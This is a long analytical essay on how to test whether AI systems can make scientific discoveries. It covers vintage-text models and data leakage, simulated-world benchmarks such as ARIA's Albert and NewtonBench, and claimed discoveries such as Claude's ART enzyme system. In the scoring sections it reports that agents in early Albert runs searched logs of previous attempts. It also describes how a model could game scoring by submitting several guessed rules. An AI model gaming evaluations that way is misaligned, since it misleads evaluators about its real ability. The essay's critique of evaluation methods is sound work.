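Most ARC questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. GPT-1900 did no better than that before its extra training in physics and conversation. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-1900 because the questions use modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, about everyday situations, in nineteenth-century prose, GPT-1900 rose from 32.3 to 36.0 per cent. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent but was still far ahead.

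### Later knowledge in old books

A vintage model is useful only if its training text is old, and dates in library catalogues are unreliable. The Decoder gives the example of a book from 1925 whose 1960 edition has a new preface. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws he had signed, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. It also had some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. The team had filtered the whole collection for anachronisms, but the filter missed these facts.

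Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running series. The catalogue may list a series under the year its first volume appeared, so a volume from the 1960s can pass as a publication from before 1913. Physics journals are also series, so the same error could let work on relativity into a training set meant to exclude it.

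The measured leakage is small. In the version of TypewriterLM trained on the most example questions, 0.6 per cent of answers about events after its cutoff, or roughly seven out of 1,168, contained correct information that was not in the question. But the same model gave such information for only 20.3 per cent of events before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events as readily as earlier ones, its training text must have covered about 3 per cent of the later events (0.6/20.3). This estimate is rough, since some of the seven answers may have been good guesses, and the text may mention leaked events less often than others. Still, a model that recalls little of its training text can show less leakage than the text contains, and a larger model trained on the same books would recall more of the leaked information.

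Another check uses surprise. For a passage x, it is

surprise = −log₂ p(x) / (length of x in bytes),

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the passage. Vintage models find descriptions of events after their cutoff more surprising on average, while a modern model shows no such rise. That is good evidence that most of the text is old. It can't rule out one stray article on relativity, which might be all that a model needs.

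Modern knowledge can also leak in after the main training, when a model learns to converse. Usually the model learns to imitate answers from a modern model, which has read modern physics. According to Luo and colleagues, Hla's model learned from such answers. The talkie team used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias for the first stage, but then had one version of Claude rate talkie's replies and another hold conversations with it. An earlier version of talkie wrote in bullet-point lists after this process. Luo and colleagues more strictly limited each answer to words from a particular old document, plus common function words such as "the". This keeps modern physics out of the answers, but may also be part of why the model is not very good at following instructions.

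Hla's physics texts date from before 1905, according to the card for the version on which the physics models build, although the original model's cutoff was 1900. Planck proposed that energy comes in discrete amounts in December 1900, between those two dates. His idea might well have appeared in the training texts of a model trained on physics up to 1905, so if the model suggested the same thing, it could be repeating Planck. Hla also trained a separate version only on physics from before 1900, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Only that version's answers would be worth much as evidence on anything to do with quanta.

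### Questions and choices made with hindsight

Even a model trained on no later texts can get the answer from the person who questions it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and compared their travel times. The times should have differed if the earth moved through the ether, the medium thought to carry light, but they found no such difference. Asimov Press's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, went on believing in the ether. Lorentz suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of their motion by just enough to hide the effect.

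A prompt that asks a vintage model what follows from the absence of an ether gives it a conclusion that most experts of the period resisted. A fairer prompt would describe Michelson and Morley's apparatus and report that the two light beams showed no difference. This still gives a lot away, because physicists in 1900 knew of thousands of experimental results and the tester has picked the one that turned out to matter. Telling the model that some observations contradict each other is also a hint, because noticing the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity was part of Einstein's achievement. Testers could reduce the problem by mixing Michelson and Morley's result with fifty others from the same decades and asking which of them needs a new theory.

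*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) raises a more general objection to rediscovery experiments. People who build a program to rediscover, say, that the planets go round the sun already know the answer, and may unknowingly represent the data in a way that favours it. The same bias can enter through training, because whoever rewards a vintage model for resolving contradictions in physics has to decide which resolutions are good, and anyone doing this in 2026 already knows which ones physicists came to accept.

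The result can also depend on how many answers a model gives and who chooses among them. A model with a 1 per cent chance of writing a paragraph that resembles the equivalence principle has about a 63 per cent chance of writing at least one in 100 independent attempts. The talkie team also allowed 100 attempts at each programming problem, but those problems come with tests that a program either passes or fails. No comparable test existed in 1907 for a new principle of physics. If a reader who has studied relativity picks the best of 1,000 paragraphs, that choice alone can supply up to log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of information, as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions.

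The number of attempts also includes attempts at training the model. Hla's page on Hugging Face lists more than a dozen versions of GPT-1900, trained with different conversation data and different kinds of reinforcement learning. Trying many versions is a normal way to develop a model, but a striking answer from the most promising version is weaker evidence than the same answer from a version chosen in advance. A convincing report would include every answer to every prompt, or at least a random sample, and physicists would grade the answers without knowing which came from the model and which came from, for example, ordinary physicists of 1900.

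### Modern models and disguised problems

A cheaper approach is to use a modern model and disguise the problem. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can reconstruct methods from research papers using only what they learned in training. An earlier workshop abstract by Mishra and colleagues described turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without their technical terms. The full study instead used 1,214 papers accepted in 2025 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

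One language model read a paper's abstract and wrote a description of the problem that left out the solution. Another model, given only this description and no internet access, proposed a method and revised it in response to criticism. A language model then judged whether the proposal was feasible and complete, and whether it matched the published method.

The best solver, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, produced a feasible and complete proposal for 70 to 79 per cent of the problems. Its rate of rediscovering the published method was 15 to 20 per cent when the judge required functional equivalence, and 75 to 84 per cent when the judge accepted conceptually close proposals. Because the definition of a match can change the result about fourfold, researchers need to fix that definition before anyone sees the answers.

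Three examples illustrate what the models could do. One problem called for a memory that stores hierarchical data. Two models independently proposed the published idea, which was to adapt a known type of memory network to hyperbolic space, a curved geometry with plenty of room for branching trees. On a problem about making a network's confidence more accurate, both proposed sound but standard statistical methods, whereas the published paper had borrowed from models of the brain. The third problem was to speed up AI agents that work one step at a time. The published solution came from processor design, where a chip predicts the next instruction and starts on it early. The models instead suggested storing earlier results and compiling the code more efficiently.

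Mishra and colleagues conclude that models do well within a familiar field but have trouble carrying an idea from one field to another. General relativity depended on such a transfer, from the geometry of curved surfaces to gravity. But their conclusion is based on relatively weak models from 2025 that had no access to the literature. In First Proof, stronger systems easily found relevant mathematics. I don't expect current models to have the same limits.

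The high success rate also calls for caution. Nobody built or tested the proposals, so "feasible" means only that a judge found them plausible on paper. When a Qwen model replaced GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the success rates of all three solvers rose, and Qwen's own rose the most, from 43.8 to 67.0 per cent. In a separate comparison, twenty human experts rated the models' proposals as more original than the published ones, but agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the papers may also have been online before the models' training ended.

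Disguising the problem would hardly work for a famous discovery. Any modern model that reads about a person who feels no weight in a falling box can recognise general relativity, whatever words the tester avoids. The method works better for obscure results, which a model is less likely to have memorised, but reconstructing an ordinary conference paper is a much smaller achievement than the one Hassabis had in mind.

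### Why a small model's failure means little

Vintage models are weak mainly because so little old text exists. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. That gives about 4 × 10²⁰ operations for the first stage of GPT-1900 and 2 × 10²² for talkie. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10²³, some 700 times as many as the first stage of GPT-1900, and was still far from able to win an olympiad medal.

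Much of the old text also contains errors because it was transcribed from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Modern transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, so using it can increase leakage.

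The talkie team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of text up to 1930, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cutoff of 1907 would leave less text. The existing collections are also almost entirely in English, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he read wrote in German. Royal Society papers make up 0.13 per cent of the text in TypewriterLM's collection, although the books from Harvard's library also include science.

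Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that large models could find general relativity from old texts and that no language model could. A model as small as GPT-1900 then fails. This failure was certain if no language model can do it, and perhaps 99.9 per cent likely even if large models can. The probability that large models can do it therefore falls from 50 per cent to 0.999/1.999, or 49.97 per cent. The 99.9 is a guess, but any figure close to 100 gives nearly the same result.

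A failure by a much stronger vintage model would be more informative, but still less than it seems, because nearly every physicist alive in 1907 had access to the same journals as Einstein and did not find general relativity either. The test would be more useful if it included smaller discoveries that several people made independently, since a competent scientist had a reasonable chance of making those.

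Testers can also compare a vintage model with a control. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of computing. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. If a twin also fails at reasoning problems of similar difficulty whose answers it has not seen, the vintage model probably fails because of its size or training rather than the age of its books.

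Training on checkable answers might make vintage models stronger without much more text. Arithmetic and geometry have not changed since 1907, so a model could practise on exercises from old textbooks while a program marks its answers. One of the versions on Hla's list appears to have had reinforcement learning in mathematics. Researchers could also use this kind of training to test directly whether contest skill helps with discovery. They could give one of two copies of the same vintage model extensive practice on contest problems, then compare how often each copy rediscovers results from after its cutoff.

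## Finding the laws of invented worlds

Testers can avoid the shortage of old text by writing a simulation whose laws differ from ours and letting a modern model run experiments in it. They then see whether the model works out the laws. The model can be any size and can have read every physics book, because no book describes the simulated world.

Suppose gravity in the invented world weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Newton's law predicts that the force between two bodies falls to 25 per cent when the distance doubles, but in the simulation it would fall to 1/2^1.5, or about 35 per cent. The model can calculate the exponent from that ratio. It must also vary the masses, in case the force depends on them differently too. Having read about Newton still helps the model choose what kind of formula to try, but repeating his formula gives a wrong answer.

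### Albert and its five worlds

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research, tried this in 2026 because its engineers wanted to settle an argument about whether AI can find rules that are more than simple variations on what it has read. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes Albert, a program made by Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha that uses a language model to run experiments in five virtual worlds. The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference (working out what causes what). Each has about five hidden rules and three to six simulated instruments, some of which measure things while others change them.

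In ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the work is divided among five roles, all played by language models:

1. The Explorer takes some first measurements.
2. The Theorist reads the results so far and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each.
3. The Director picks the most useful hypothesis to test, or ends the run by submitting a theory.
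4. The Technician carries out the experiment and may not change the plan.
5. The Chronicler summarises old records when they become too long for the model to read.

The second, third and fourth steps repeat for up to 24 hours.

ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data. Information still leaked in early runs, when some agents searched the logs of previous attempts, so ARIA now isolates each run.

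GPT and Gemini models score a theory by counting how many of the hidden rules it contains, and people have checked many of the counts. Partly correct rules get no credit, and there is no penalty for wrong ones. Each model being tested gets three runs in each world, and only its best run is used. ARIA then adds the scores from the five worlds and scales the total to lie between 0 and 1.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
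|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | All rules but one | All rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Physics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |

If the causal world also has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. Those totals are close, but the two models' results in chemistry were very different. In ecology, genetics and physics, there were some rules that no model found.

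ARIA also plotted the scores of successive models, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to these two, and found a significant rise over the six months before June 2026. It planned to keep the page updated and add other companies' models. This evidence covers only two families of models and about 25 rules, but tests elsewhere with newer models also suggest improvement.

### What best-of-three scoring adds

Taking the best of three runs raises a score even if the model gets no better. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of five rules in any run, independently of the others, it finds an average of 2.5 rules per run, which is a score of 0.50. In the best of three runs, it finds an average of 3.4 rules, which is a score of 0.68.

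The method also favours inconsistent models. A model that finds three rules in each of its three runs scores 3, while a model that finds one, three and five rules scores 5, although both average three.

Not penalising wrong rules can also raise scores by rewarding guesses. For example, a model might have established three of a world's five rules and know that heat affects a reaction, but be unable to tell which of four formulas describes the effect. If it submits one formula, it has a one-in-four chance of another point. If it submits all four as separate rules, it is sure of the point and scores 4 out of 5, despite including three false rules. Deducting a point for each false rule would reduce its score to 1. ARIA does not report that any model did this, and its judges might have objected, but the published scoring does not discourage it.

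A similar test shows how large the first effect can be. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave models 22 invented worlds of moving particles. To pass a world, a model had to predict the paths of new particles within a set error and also explain the law correctly in words. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4 per cent of the worlds on a single try, 43.1 per cent when any of three tries counted, and 50 per cent with five. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7, 30.8 and 36.4 per cent respectively.

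If Claude's chance of passing had been 26.4 per cent in every world, three tries would have raised its score to 60 per cent (1 − 0.736³). Its score rose much less because it passed some worlds repeatedly and others never. Best-of-three scoring therefore helps most in worlds that a model passes only some of the time, and no single correction would convert ARIA's scores into scores for one run.

A researcher with three competing theories also has no answer key to show which is best. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, let models choose among their own attempts and found that the models captured only a small part of the possible gain. Weaker models often came up with laws as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones. In Albert's score, a model gets credit for a choice that ARIA's judges made for it.

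None of this explains the rise over six months very well, because ARIA scored the older models in the same way.

### Altered laws and hidden particles

Because Albert's rules are secret, outsiders can't judge how hard they were to find. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) published the laws they used in *NewtonBench*. They changed operations or exponents in 12 well-known laws of physics to make 108 new ones, then placed each new law in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the easiest setting, the model chooses the inputs and sees the law's output. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger system. The model is given the system's other equations but sees only its final outputs, so it has to work backwards to the missing law. An answer counts as correct if it has the same mathematical form as the hidden law, whatever the values of its physical constants.

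GPT-5 found 75.9 per cent of the laws, averaged over four runs. It solved 90.3 per cent of the easiest tasks but 40.3 per cent of the hardest, which placed the most heavily altered laws in the most complex systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 96.5 to 16.7 per cent, and none of the other nine models reached 6 per cent on the hardest tasks. Because these scores are averages, they show what to expect from one try, unlike Albert's.

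Even the lowest level of random measurement noise that Zheng and colleagues tried, 0.0001, cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16 per cent. A tool for running programs raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.8 to 18.9 per cent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.6 to 40.9. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the stronger models used the tool to fit a formula that was nearly right and then stopped looking for a better one, though they call their evidence only suggestive. ARIA reports a similar result. When Albert had to mix 40 simulated compounds into the best possible material, letting it write code or keep notes on strategy between runs helped surprisingly little.

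NewtonBench specifies which quantities matter. In some of the worlds that Wiemann and colleagues built, the model has to work this out itself, because there are invisible particles or an extra dimension. The best models consistently failed in worlds like these, often because they had not experimented enough. One model measured at too few moments to notice that a force changed over time.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, studied the causes of failure more systematically, using a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on NewtonBench. The model made claims that its own data did not support in 25.1 per cent of runs, considered too narrow a range of hypotheses in 16.9 per cent, and kept a hypothesis after identifying evidence against it in 15.7 per cent. The last failure is similar to one Thomas Wolf described when he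 wrote that good students find it hard to doubt what they have learned.

Yu and colleagues partly corrected this stubbornness by adding software that lists every hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, and makes the model review the list before it answers. Stubbornness fell to 9.5 per cent of runs, and the share of laws found rose from 46.6 to 60.9 per cent. Narrow searching fell only slightly, to 14.8 per cent. Better records evidently help a model more with giving up bad ideas than with thinking of good ones.

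The newest models do better without such help. Huang and colleagues built simulations around 118 problems from current research, each governed by a published formula whose structure they had changed, for example by adding a term. GPT-6 scored 72.5 per cent in September 2026, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.5, the best GPT model in ARIA's test. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But a model gets half marks for giving the published formula without any of the changes, so one that could recall every formula would score 50 per cent without finding anything new. No model could recall even half of the formulas from a list of the variables alone, so most had to work out some of the published formulas too.

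### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A formula can fit the data well and still be wrong about the world. On a problem in nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula contained a peak that does not exist. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same real data and found that the model with the better fit also had the more scientifically sound formula only 53.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

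In astronomy, too, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits without knowing the force that Isaac Newton later used to explain those shapes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns about the force. The network was a transformer, the type behind language models, with 109 million parameters. It trained on 10 million simulated solar systems by predicting each next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

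Accuracy on orbits could not show how the network made its predictions, so Vafa and colleagues gave it a new task. By Newton's law, the force between a star and a planet is

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network a little further on a few correct forces and had it predict the rest. If it already represented masses and distances as Newton's theory does, a few examples should have been enough, because the force is a simple function of them.

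A planet's mass does not show in its orbit, since heavy and light bodies fall alike. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in their main search for a formula by including two known forces from each test system in the extra training. Within one system, only the distance changes.

The network still did badly. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different "law" to its answers in each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. As a control, the researchers gave the same few forces to a very simple method that could see the true masses, positions and velocities. The program recovered Newton's law from that method's answers every time, so the examples contained enough information.

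The method separates prediction from understanding by giving a network a few forces and testing whether it can work out the rest. A network that has memorised patterns in orbits may predict the next position as well as one that has found gravity, but only the latter should pass this test. Vafa and colleagues found the same gap between prediction and understanding with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose legal ones, but often got the board wrong when asked to reconstruct it. The wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one, so the networks had learned as much about the board as their training task required.

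Part of the failure with orbits came from the network's design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the network divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn from scratch which ones were neighbours. The researchers instead used ordinary numbers and added some noise in training. A network given the last 100 positions then represented the size and shape of the ellipse, which is how Kepler described orbits, while one given only the last two represented the force almost exactly. Two positions a short time apart show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all you need to predict its motion with Newton's theory.

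The Keplerian network predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately, so anyone choosing between the two by their predictions would have rejected the Newtonian one. However, Liu and colleagues knew to limit the network to two positions because they already knew Newton's theory. They also showed only that one can read the force off the network's internal numbers, not that the network can use it on a new task.

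Unlike these networks, the agents in NewtonBench choose their own experiments and have to write down a law. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small trial with three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions of a planet with ten values of the force, but no hint that the values were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. We can infer little from this about models in late 2026. But accurate prediction is still weak evidence that a model has found the law behind the data, much as a correct contest solution is weak evidence about how the solver reached it.

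### Where the questions and instruments come from

People wrote all the laws in these worlds, mostly using ideas physicists already have. The hidden laws in NewtonBench are famous laws with a few changes. One world in DiscoverPhysics has a force that decays exponentially with distance, a form physicists have known since the 1930s. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are unusual rather than genuinely novel. Small changes to Newton's formula would never have led to the curved spacetime of general relativity.

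Models tested on DiscoverPhysics are also told that the laws may differ from our own, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself that Newton's theory needed replacing. Of the 15 basic scenes in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), 14 change one physical law each, but the first is an ordinary room with three balls and a grey tile that does nothing. This is a useful precaution, since a model that reports a strange law there is inventing one because it expects to find one. Albert's scoring would not penalize such an invention.

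Albert's instruments are a further hint, because someone chose them to suit the hidden rules. Picking the right one out of six is real experimental work, but it is easier than realising that the necessary instrument does not exist yet, as Albert Michelson did before he built one to look for the ether. Because the instruments are simulated, the model also avoids the practical problems of laboratory work.

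Finally, somebody built rules into every world for the solver to find. Albert's Director decides which hypothesis to test next, but never whether the subject deserves another year of work or whether a different one would be more fruitful. ARIA raises the related question of whether models can invent new categories and hypotheses that go "against the canon", but its worlds do not settle it. The agency doubts that a proper test would support the usual criticism of models on this point, and has invited proposals for such a test.

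## A reported discovery in biology and the skills of the laboratory

Research on real organisms has no answer key, so biologists who report something new have to convince their colleagues with experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first finding from a research group that the company had formed that spring with its own laboratory. Claude agents had noticed an enzyme system in viruses that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Within days a biologist in Copenhagen said that his team had already found the same system and had been sharing its work with Claude.

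### From 1.9 billion protein clusters to one array

The agents were looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend themselves against phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they thought language models could help. Conventional software finds relatives of a known enzyme and sorts them by predefined features, so it misses oddities it has no category for. Experts can spot oddities, but they can't keep up with databases that double in size every four years.

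Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family and a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they gave the model, Claude Mythos 5, a single instruction to find new reverse transcriptase systems. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. The search ran for 21.5 hours and 949 sessions without human input. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

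The report that became famous came from a side investigation, in which an agent read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, the agent counted the repeats, compared them with known biological systems and looked for earlier papers. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and an array of 3 to 21 repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. In CRISPR, a similar array stores RNA guides, each of which leads a protein to a matching piece of DNA or RNA. ART has none of the *cas* genes that usually accompany a CRISPR array.

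This was unlike a contest problem, because the brief did not mention arrays. In Charles Sanders Peirce's account, abduction starts from a surprising fact, and here an agent found one in an enormous amount of unremarkable data. But it did not have to decide that reverse transcriptases were worth studying. Biologists already knew that in bacteria these enzymes often occur next to a partner gene and DNA that codes for RNA, so an expert would have known roughly where to look for something odd. Anthropic also says that one team does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments, so Claude may have had practice in this kind of search.

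### What biologists know about ART

According to the announcement, quoted in *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026), earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Claude "appears to be the first" to notice the array and the partner gene. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) reports that people did all the laboratory work that followed and confirmed that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection.

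| Claim about ART | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The enzyme, partner gene and array occur together | DNA sequences |
| The array produces short RNAs | Laboratory tests and published infection data |
| The enzyme is active | None yet |
| The enzyme works on those RNAs | None yet |
| The system does a particular job for the phage | None yet |

Anthropic still described ART's function as unknown in the version of its announcement last edited on 28 October. The company is optimistic because only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a sensible reason to investigate but weak evidence about what ART does, because the sample is small and includes only systems whose functions researchers had already identified.

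Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* quotes a widely shared post by a biologist who wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the biologist added that the real discoveries come from working out what the system does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. But Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed the material and called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery.

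The history of CRISPR gives both sides some support. Japanese researchers described its repeats in 1987 without knowing what they were for. Experiments showed in 2007 that the repeats are part of a bacterial immune system, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. The 1987 observation was necessary, but few people would have called it a major discovery at the time. Zhang's own group has since gone further with another family of repeat arrays, called TIGR. According to the McGovern Institute at MIT, the group found the arrays by searching databases for proteins that share the structural feature that CRISPR's Cas9 uses to hold its RNA guide, and then showed experimentally that the arrays' RNAs guide proteins to matching DNA. Nobody has done the equivalent experiments for ART.

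A discovery has to be new, correct and important to its field. The array exists and produces RNA, so that much of the claim is correct, but nobody can judge the array's importance until someone finds out what it does. Whether the finding was new depends on the outcome of the dispute with the Copenhagen group.

### The Copenhagen team's objection

Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen is the first author of *UG/Abi*, an earlier survey of a large family of bacterial reverse transcriptases, which he wrote with Gao, Zhang and other colleagues. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had shared its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched it.

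Mestre regularly used Claude in his work and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies this, but *Media Monitor* reports that he is giving up Claude anyway.

The denial does not explain why the two findings match, but there are innocent explanations. Two groups that search similar databases for the same enzymes may well find the same array, and Claude has presumably trained on papers by Mestre and others that point towards these enzymes. How independently Claude worked is a separate question, since Anthropic says only that its scientists gave "high-level direction". Different records would help to answer each of the open questions:

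| Question | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Did both teams find the same system? | Copenhagen's dated drafts and sequence files |
| Had the team described it to Claude before Mythos 5's training ended? | The chats, with their dates and privacy settings |
| Did the chats enter the training data? | An outside auditor's search of that data |
| Did anyone at Anthropic read the chats? | Logs of who opened them |
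| How much did people guide the search? | The full brief, all 949 transcripts and records of earlier trial runs |

Yoon and colleagues rely on the session transcripts as evidence that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Both findings are consistent with an independent discovery, but a transcript records what an agent read and wrote during the search, not what it had learned in training. The internal signals would presumably respond to the repeats even if the model had already read about them. The transcripts of the final search also would not show whether earlier trials had taught people where to look.

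Anthropic could also repeat the search by giving the same brief to a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first described its result to Claude. If that model also found ART, the chats were not necessary for the find. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the original find came from a detour that agents might seldom take. If each search had a 10 per cent chance of finding ART, ten independent searches would all miss it about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

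Who was first matters a great deal to Mestre, as it did to Tristan Buckmaster in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof, but it matters less as evidence about Claude. If neither the model nor anyone guiding it had access to the Copenhagen result, Claude found something that no published paper described, even if a few people in Denmark already knew about it.

### Google's AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

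In an earlier case, researchers had arranged a similar coincidence. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini model that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London tested it on a question that their team had already answered in unpublished experiments. This made it a known-answer research question, like those in First Proof.

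cf-PICIs are pieces of DNA that live in bacterial chromosomes and travel between cells in shells like those of a virus. The question was why nearly identical cf-PICIs occur in quite different species of bacteria, when a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) usually infects only a narrow range of hosts. The team had found that the shells form without tails and use tails from various phages. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so shells with different tails can carry the same DNA into different species. After two days, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first among its hypotheses.

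Penadés told the BBC he was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Google said it did not. But the researchers had given the system a lot of help in the prompt, which contained a page of background and two research papers. One of them, a 2023 paper by Penadés's own group, already had the idea of borrowed tails in its title, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*.

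The 2023 paper still lacked one step. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that when the team wrote it, they thought cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Later experiments showed that cf-PICIs could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The co-scientist may have reached the right answer partly because it did not take into account the supposed restriction that had held the researchers back. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system had put them together.

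Combining published findings can be a real contribution to science, and the team thought that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved it years. But news reports that compared the co-scientist's two days with the team's ten years were misleading, because the team spent much of its time on experiments and the co-scientist did none.

The two cases are evidence of different abilities. The co-scientist had the relevant papers and answered a precise question that experts had chosen, and they could confirm its answer because they had already done the experiments. Claude had a much vaguer task and noticed something that nobody had asked about, but could not establish its function.

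### Why a claim about nature takes longer to check

After experts had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a program checked the proof in 28 minutes, leaving very little doubt. An experiment gives weaker support for a claim, because its result can also come from chance, a contaminated sample or an unnoticed difference between two test tubes.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in ten of a model's hypotheses is true. An experiment detects a true effect 80 per cent of the time and gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. After one positive result, the probability that the hypothesis is true is

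(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

A second, independent positive result raises the probability to about 0.97. But if both experiments had the same hidden fault, the second would add much less. Biologists therefore use controls, which are comparisons that differ only in the factor being tested.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment that needed both repetition and controls. GPT-5 had to improve a standard cloning method, in which scientists join pieces of DNA into a ring that bacteria then take up and copy. In each round, the model proposed 8 to 10 changes to the joining reaction. People carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies that grew and gave the best results back to the model. They used standard prompts and suggested no ideas.

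Over five rounds the laboratory tested 44 versions of the reaction, measuring each one once. Picking the best of these results is risky. If none of the changes had any effect and the errors followed a bell curve, the best result would still be, on average, about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean by luck. When the scientists retested the top eight versions, many showed smaller effects. The strongest version that held up came from the fifth round.

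That reaction added two proteins, RecA and gp32. Biochemists had studied how they interact, but OpenAI believes nobody had previously used them together in a laboratory method. Either protein alone made the reaction less efficient than the standard method, but the two together made it 2.6 times as efficient, so the changes in temperature and timing alone cannot explain the improvement. OpenAI's explanation, that gp32 untangles the loose ends of DNA and RecA matches them up, is still a hypothesis.

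OpenAI's headline figure was a 79-fold improvement in cloning. Most of it came from a simpler change to the step in which bacteria take up the DNA. Spinning the cells down and removing half the liquid raised efficiency 36-fold by itself. Scientists had already reported a similar method that concentrates the cells earlier. The result is useful and somewhat original, but OpenAI does not expect the new joining reaction to replace the standard one for most purposes.

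The experiment was also unusually easy to score, since more colonies with the right DNA meant a better method. Each cycle took only one or two days. ART has no such score, because nobody knows what the system does. Scientists first have to decide what to measure.

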